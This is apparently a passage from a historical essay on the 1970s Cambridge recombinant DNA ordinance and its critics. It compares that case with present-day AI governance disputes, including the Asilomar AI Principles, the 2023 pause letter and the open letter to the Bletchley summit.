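| A halt to all work combining genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally | Research allowed up to P3 with EK2 organisms, and a ban on anything rated more hazardous, including P4 work |

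Institutions also had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to monitor workers' gut bacteria, and report unusual illnesses. Laboratories working at P2 or P3 had to be free of rodents and insects, which addressed Wald's concern about ants. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city committee still had to approve the change, so Cambridge did not have to relax its rules whenever NIH did.

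### The group's verdict, and its share of the credit

Park and Thacher thought the board's most important achievement was showing that people without scientific training could judge experts and make sound public policy. But they said the board had never examined who stood to gain from genetic engineering, who would bear the indirect costs, or what alternatives everyone was ignoring. They blamed its narrow assignment and the weakness of the political movement around it more than they blamed its members, and thought it would have been "bizarre indeed" for the board to widen the inquiry by itself.

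The criticism is fair, because the board said who should decide about risks but left the purposes of the research to the people who did and funded it. It called the philosophical issues profound and said they were beyond its charge. Cambridge had changed who took part but kept nearly the same agenda as Asilomar. Park and Thacher also warned that other cities could not count on a city manager choosing such an independent panel.

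Science for the People was one of several causes of the ordinance, and probably not the decisive one. The *Phoenix* made Harvard's plan widely known. Mayor Vellucci could call hearings and had a political reason to do so. Harvard's dissenting biologists exposed a split within the profession, and Sullivan gave that split as his reason for keeping biologists off the board. Without Vellucci, Cambridge might have ended up like Michigan, where the university approved its own research after a large public debate.

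The group supplied arguments, witnesses and technical knowledge. Since the open letter, it had argued that laboratories affected a wider community, and Scheffler thinks this prepared the way for the city's alarm. Members warned that the new laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Vellucci and his colleagues then treated the matter as a question of municipal public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad legal powers. The group's influence shows most clearly in the provisions for technicians, training and enforcement, which closely match its earlier demands. Even on these points, the board also heard from technicians directly and took some of its conditions from other studies.

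### Biogen and the firms that came later

By 1980 the ordinance was barely functioning. The city's biohazards committee had lost members, and in 1978 the council had accidentally repealed the rules the committee was supposed to apply. The error came to light because Biogen, which wanted an American laboratory, asked about the rules. Biogen was a biotechnology firm founded by scientists from several countries, including some from Harvard and MIT.

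One of the company's investors had warned against Cambridge because of the biohazards committee. But its American advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT. Its managers found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and the officials they met in Malden were nervous. Cambridge had stricter rules, but an internal document said that there "the battle […] has been fought".

The company helped the city revise the ordinance to cover manufacturing. The review board met again and found that many buildings near the site relied on wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. It also accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it objected to an annual review of its permit, because the city could then shut down a plant that had cost millions of dollars. The council settled on an annual inspection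 and passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci voting against it. Two years later he joked about Biogen's tax payments at the opening of its pilot plant.

Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to set up in places without rules. About 200 residents turned out in Somerville to question its plans, and the aldermen seemed ready to ban the research altogether. Hundreds more attended hearings in Boston. The company opened a laboratory there but moved to Cambridge in 1982. The state's biotechnology trade association later urged other towns to adopt ordinances modelled on Cambridge's, partly because banks were reluctant to lend for laboratories that local opposition might delay. Scheffler reports that 90 communities in the Boston area had rules by 2024.

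Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry to grow there. His evidence shows that companies preferred settled rules to unsettled ones, but not that they preferred strict rules to lax ones. Biogen wanted to be near the universities in any case, and Californian firms sought out towns that were unlikely to interfere. Still, the history is hard to reconcile with the warning that a city's own rules would drive research away.

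The critics' success also helped the industry. The trade association's model ordinance gave decisions to local health boards rather than public hearings, which made the decisions more predictable for companies and gave residents less chance to intervene. By then most of the activists had moved on to cloning, genetic screening and the worldwide effects of biotechnology. King admitted in 2025 that he and his allies had helped build the industry and had not appreciated it at the time, because they were upset that the controls were too lax.

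### Delay, and no federal law

Scientists complained that the restrictions held back their research. Workers in a Harvard laboratory told Chira that, without the restrictions, they could have pursued a discovery that University of California researchers made in the spring of 1977. David Baltimore protested to MIT's provost that Cambridge forbade experiments that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, took some of his gene-cloning work to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, because he expected delays at home.

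The losses were real, but the moratorium caused only part of them. Harvard had no finished P3 laboratory during those seven months, and its biologists had to borrow space elsewhere even after the ban ended. Baltimore's complaint was about the ordinance, which kept some experiments out of Cambridge for longer. Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, was unsympathetic. He thought that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, scientists had a reason to create them.

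The critics had less success in Washington. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none became law. Some scientists and drug companies had come to support legislation, mainly because they wanted a national standard that would override local rules in cities like Cambridge. Harvard lobbied hard for such a standard, and with two other universities it formed a group called Friends of DNA, whose newsletter went to about 75 universities. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts wanted to let cities set stricter rules. As the dispute dragged on, new evidence made the research look safer, and support for any law faded.

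Private companies therefore escaped national rules, as Science for the People had feared. When Kennedy asked Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, whether industry was taking equally strict precautions, Fredrickson said he thought it very probable but did not know. Yet the law Harvard wanted would have overridden the Cambridge ordinance, the critics' main achievement, so the ordinance survived because the law failed.

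### What the safety record answers

The feared epidemics did not occur. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared in about fifteen years. In June 2026 Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reported no known public health crisis linked to the research anywhere, although 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge alone. Distillations says that NIH relaxed its rules so far that Harvard never used the laboratory it had planned for recombinant DNA work and turned it into offices.

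This is strong evidence against the critics' most alarming predictions. Strict containment cannot fully explain the record, because NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and the amount of research then grew enormously. In 1976 the group claimed that less strictly contained experiments might be as dangerous as P3 work. That claim now looks wrong in the sense its members intended, since neither kind caused an outbreak. The record also counts against the national moratorium they proposed that autumn, which would have covered nearly all work across species and had no fixed end. A long halt would have delayed human insulin made by bacteria, which replaced insulin from cows and pigs.

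The later absence of harm does not show that caution was foolish in 1976, when nobody had the evidence. Fredrickson argued that people judging the Asilomar conference should ignore that absence, and the critics deserve the same treatment. The absence of epidemics also cannot settle whether individual technicians fell ill, which is why the review board wanted a register of workers. People did make the kind of mistake that King had described to the council. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from the sewers. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous.

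The argument about self-interest does not depend on how dangerous the bacteria were. Ptashne, who defended the research before the Cambridge council in 1976, went on to found the Genetics Institute. That does not prove he had a company in mind at the time, and his assurances about safety have held up well, but the council was right not to rely on them alone. Nobody in Cambridge held a hearing on who should profit from a technique developed with public money.

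## Does the case carry over to criticism of AI governance?

People who write about AI often cite the Asilomar conference and sometimes the Cambridge hearings, but they rarely mention the open letter. Developers and safety researchers have treated the conference as a model, while their critics have treated it as a warning.

### Asilomar as a model and as a warning

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only meeting on AI at the Asilomar conference grounds, a site it chose deliberately, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and long-term risks. In March 2023 the institute published a letter that cited the principles and called for a six-month pause in training systems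 more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Rogers (2023), who had covered the 1975 conference as a journalist, compared this pause letter with the Berg letter.

The resemblance is only partial. The Berg letter named particular experiments, everyone observed its pause, and specific containment rules followed. The 2017 principles are too general to inspect a laboratory against. One, for example, says that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. The call for a pause came six years later, and the leading companies went on training their models.

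Grace (2015) made a more careful comparison in *The Asilomar Conference*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. She asked whether the biologists' experience gave grounds for optimism about AI safety. She found that both the biologists and people working on AI safety had to speculate about risks with little evidence. But the biologists had more support from leading scientists in their field, and they faced hazards that could arise almost at once.

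Other writers draw simpler lessons. A commentary in Fortune (2024) argues that scientists should design the guardrails for AI because they understand their own creations, and gives Asilomar as an example. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which discusses AI systems that do research, cites the conference as a precedent for restricting the spread of dangerous knowledge. This overstates the precedent, because the biologists restricted experiments but not publication.

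*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the Future of Life Institute adopted both the name and the faults of the 1975 conference: invited experts chose the questions, the public could only react, and companies kept control. The paper also describes a meeting held at Asilomar in 2000 on the conference's legacy, organised by Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken in 1975. The participants agreed that the original approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had grown stronger. The paper is less convincing when it treats the pause letter as a service to industry, since it also says that a pause would conflict with the companies' pursuit of profit.

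*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) compares the topics left off the Asilomar agenda with the "red lines" that a European Commission expert group on AI removed from its work. Hurlbut argues that scientific self-regulation can win public acquiescence for a while but has ended in distrust. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, made a similar argument in February 2025 at a session called "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?". According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025), she said relying on technical experts had kept scientists from understanding what worried the public.

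The Cambridge case is more hopeful. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser use the review board to argue that researchers' self-policing is not enough and that non-specialists can help write workable rules. They add that residents of other university cities, including Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego, also debated local rules. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a 2026 essay on the Cambridge hearings by the historian Luis Campos, and a placard from the summer of 1976 that read "No recombination without representation!" Both accounts credit the rules with helping Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. That is generous, because the ordinance was barely functioning when Biogen arrived.

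Neither Blue and Hogan nor Aidinoff and Kaiser mention the open letter, although both pairs make its central argument. The campaigners who wrote to the British prime minister in 2023 did not mention it either. There is no sign that today's critics learned from Science for the People, so the comparison depends on how similar the two situations are.

### The letter to the Bletchley summit

The nearest modern counterpart to the 1975 letter appeared on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In it, more than 100 organisations and individuals told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The TUC's list of signers includes Amnesty International,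 Mozilla and the main American union federation.

| | Asilomar, February 1975 | Bletchley, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Molecular biologists, for the National Academy of Sciences | The British government |
| Guests | Mostly research biologists, with 16 journalists and four lawyers | 27 other governments, 7 international bodies, 40 companies and related bodies, 46 academic and civil-society bodies |
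| Trade unions on the guest list | None | None |
| Main subject | Laboratory hazards | Dangers from the most capable AI systems |
| Critics outside | Nine scientists | Unions, human rights groups, technology campaigners, academics |
| Their demand | No end to the moratorium until the public could take part | An "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm |
| Response | Participants received the letter but never formally discussed it | Wide press coverage, but no union on the guest list as updated the next day |

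The signers complained that large technology companies dominated the event, but academic and civil-society bodies outnumbered companies on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list. Many of those bodies, however, were universities and research institutes, which do not represent workers or people refused a loan. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, said that the venue was small and the meeting had to be tightly focused (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, 2023). The Asilomar organisers had given a similar reason for limiting attendance. A small venue does not explain why the list included 40 companies and related bodies but no union.

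Critics had better access than Science for the People had in 1975. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, had signed the letter and were on the guest list. On the second day AI Now's director, Amba Kak, told ministers and company executives that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors" (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired a session and signed a critical statement from civil-society participants. The statement, published by the AI Now Institute as *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, described its signers as "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected. The summit had admitted expert critics, much as the Asilomar organisers had tried to do by inviting Beckwith.

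Their complaint about the agenda was largely fair. Four of the eight discussions on the first day were about risks. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), three of these dealt with deliberate misuse, unexpected leaps in capability and loss of human control. Only the fourth, Schaake's, was devoted to effects on society, such as election disruption and inequality. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out harm to the workers who label data for AI systems.

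The two disputes are reversed, however, on the timing of harms. The Asilomar organisers kept to immediate hazards and put off distant uses as speculative, while their critics wanted to discuss those uses. The Bletchley organisers concentrated on future dangers, and weapons, which the Asilomar organisers had excluded, came up in the first session. The Bletchley critics wanted to discuss people who had already been fired by an algorithm or wrongly singled out by a police system. The complaint that both sets of critics share is that the organisers chose the subjects on which technical experts would have most to say, not that the risks were speculative.

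The signers in 2023 had less leverage than those in 1975, when Science for the People was asking to extend a pause already in force. The letter to Sunak called for "a powerful say" but did not explain who would choose the representatives or what they could block. The civil-society participants were more specific. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing, make companies legally liable and empower regulators to impose penalties.

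The press covered the letter widely. The organisers' own list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries, including the BBC's main evening news programmes. But two days was too little time to change a summit, just as the third morning had been too late at Asilomar. The UK government could also answer that it had already consulted people, since its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions a ministerial roundtable with civil-society groups. In the summaries of two Bletchley sessions, the chairs called for governments to involve citizens or hear from the public, but the government published the summaries with a note that they were not its policy.

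### After Bletchley

The subject widened at the 2025 Paris summit, where the French government promoted AI built in the public interest. This was closer to what the critics had wanted. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, the two supported the aim but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted the market power of a few companies. They objected that promises of higher productivity dominated the agenda at workers' expense. They still did not believe that the public was setting the agenda, and thought a ground-up one would "germinate best outside the confines of the Summit".

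Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data and was one of the 2023 organisers, now chairs a government panel on responsible AI that first met in March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). The panel is meant to draw on frontline public-sector workers as well as industry, academics and civil society. In that respect it resembles the safety committees that Allen Silverstone proposed to NIH in 1975. But Silverstone wanted committees that could restrict hazardous work, whereas this panel gives advice and helps to shape standards.

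Other critics object to the exclusion of whole countries, which seats for British unions would not fix. In the summer of 2026, a group of experts published a letter calling for new institutions to govern AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* complains that most of the signers worked at American and European institutions, and predicts that bodies created in Washington and allied forums would leave everyone else "managing the consequences".

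### Wider participation and stricter safety

Science for the People's letter asked for both a longer pause and a say for the public. In the AI debate, these demands mostly come from different people. The pause letter's stated purpose was to give AI laboratories and experts time to write safety protocols. The letter to Sunak asked for participation and did not mention a pause. An official session at Bletchley went further than that letter on pausing, since its summary says that a pause in some frontier development might be suitable.

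Some advocates of participation opposed the pause letter outright. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter exaggerated what AI systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. Like Blue and Hogan, they also objected to its promise of giving society "a chance to adapt", which implies that someone else will decide what society has to adapt to.

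Either group could cite the 1975 letter, but only for half of what it asked. Its signers wanted research to wait until other people could take part, rather than until experts felt ready. The 2023 signers did not ask for this. Giving the public a say also does not always delay research. Residents had a say through the Cambridge review board, and they let the research go ahead.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, worried that even talking about risks might help companies at people's expense. She told Scientific American that regulation should begin with how to protect people. Kostia Bergman had made much the same complaint about the focus on containment.

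### Companies, funders and cities

Paul Berg doubted that his conference could be repeated in an industry. In a 2008 article that Blue and Hogan quote, he urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominated a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late". Commercial interests already existed in 1975, as Stanford's patent application shows, but most of the researchers worked for universities or public institutes. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and competition affects what they disclose. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of how it had trained GPT-4, according to Quartz. Sunak acknowledged before the summit that only the organisations developing the technology were testing its safety, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded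 ‘missed opportunity’*. The conflict-of-interest argument is therefore stronger against AI companies than it was against the biologists.

Companies may still follow rules once they exist. Grace reports that biotechnology firms followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities, even though the guidelines were not binding on companies. The firms had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply. Her evidence includes David Baltimore's recollection that everyone in industry obeyed, but Baltimore had helped to design the system.

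The biologists also had a funder that could enforce rules. NIH paid for so much of the research that its conditions applied to almost every academic laboratory, and critics who wanted a change knew which committee to write to. No single funder has that power over AI companies. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to keep discussing safety, and Sunak had already said that Britain would not rush to regulate. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes computing power as a substitute means of control, because the most capable systems need so much of it that regulators could restrict access to it. A government would still have to take on that power, and critics would then want to know who advised it.

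Local control is harder to carry over to AI. Cambridge could regulate Harvard, and forbid a P4 experiment there, because the laboratory, its drains and the people living near them were all within the city. The chairs at Bletchley pointed out that a system built in one country can quickly be used in another, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly. A city council cannot protect its residents in the same way from a model trained elsewhere.

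But many of the harms described in the letter to Sunak happen where a particular employer, lender or police force uses a system. Aidinoff and Kaiser give the example of facial recognition, which thousands of American police forces can buy without regulation or oversight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms. Almost all produced false matches far more often for some groups than for others, with rates over 100 times higher for men from West Africa than for men from Eastern Europe. Police have wrongly arrested several Black men after false matches. A city that controls its own police can stop them using the software, so the Cambridge precedent fits the use of AI better than its development.

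The nine signers of the 1975 letter understood the experiments in detail, but most of the groups that wrote to Sunak cannot build or fully examine a leading AI model. This is why the civil-society participants demanded access on terms set by regulators and researchers. Without that access, they are at a disadvantage in arguments about weapons or loss of control, where companies hold much of the evidence. They need it less in arguments about dismissals or welfare decisions, because the people affected can describe what happened to them.

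Some technically expert critics work inside the industry, but their jobs are less secure than Ruth Hubbard's was as a tenured professor. Google, for example, fired Gebru and Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics there.

### Urgency and expertise

Sunak defended the summit by saying that people did not need to worry about catastrophic dangers from AI yet, but that these would be extremely serious if they came about. He also asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. One Bletchley session concluded that companies had to improve their safety policies in "months, not years". If that is right, a long public debate about lending algorithms could delay work on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a question that few members of the public could judge anyway. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the 1975 conference had succeeded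 largely because it kept to scientific questions.

The civil-society participants at Bletchley answered that society would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow" without laws and institutions able to deal with today's. This argument is persuasive for independent testing, legal liability and powers to punish companies, which would help against both present and future harms. It is weaker for specialised dangers, because enforcing discrimination law does not show whether a model can help design a pathogen. The signers of the letter to Sunak also called existential risks "remote", which is harder to defend now. By September 2026, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* was discussing how to limit access to AI systems that can rapidly produce new scientific knowledge.

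Critics have a better answer in what Berg and Baltimore also told Grace, that a conference like theirs was poorly suited to disputes that are not mainly scientific, such as the one over stem cells. AI governance involves technical questions, such as whether a model can help make a weapon, but also non-technical ones, such as how much risk a company may impose on other people and who can order it to stop. The Cambridge board could settle such non-technical questions after hearing from the biologists. The four months it took would be too long in an emergency, but a standing body would not have to start from nothing each time.

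People who care only about preventing a catastrophe also have a reason to want outsiders involved. Grace found that the biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Even Robert Pollack, who first objected to Berg's experiment, said he would probably have explained away his fears if his own work had been at stake.
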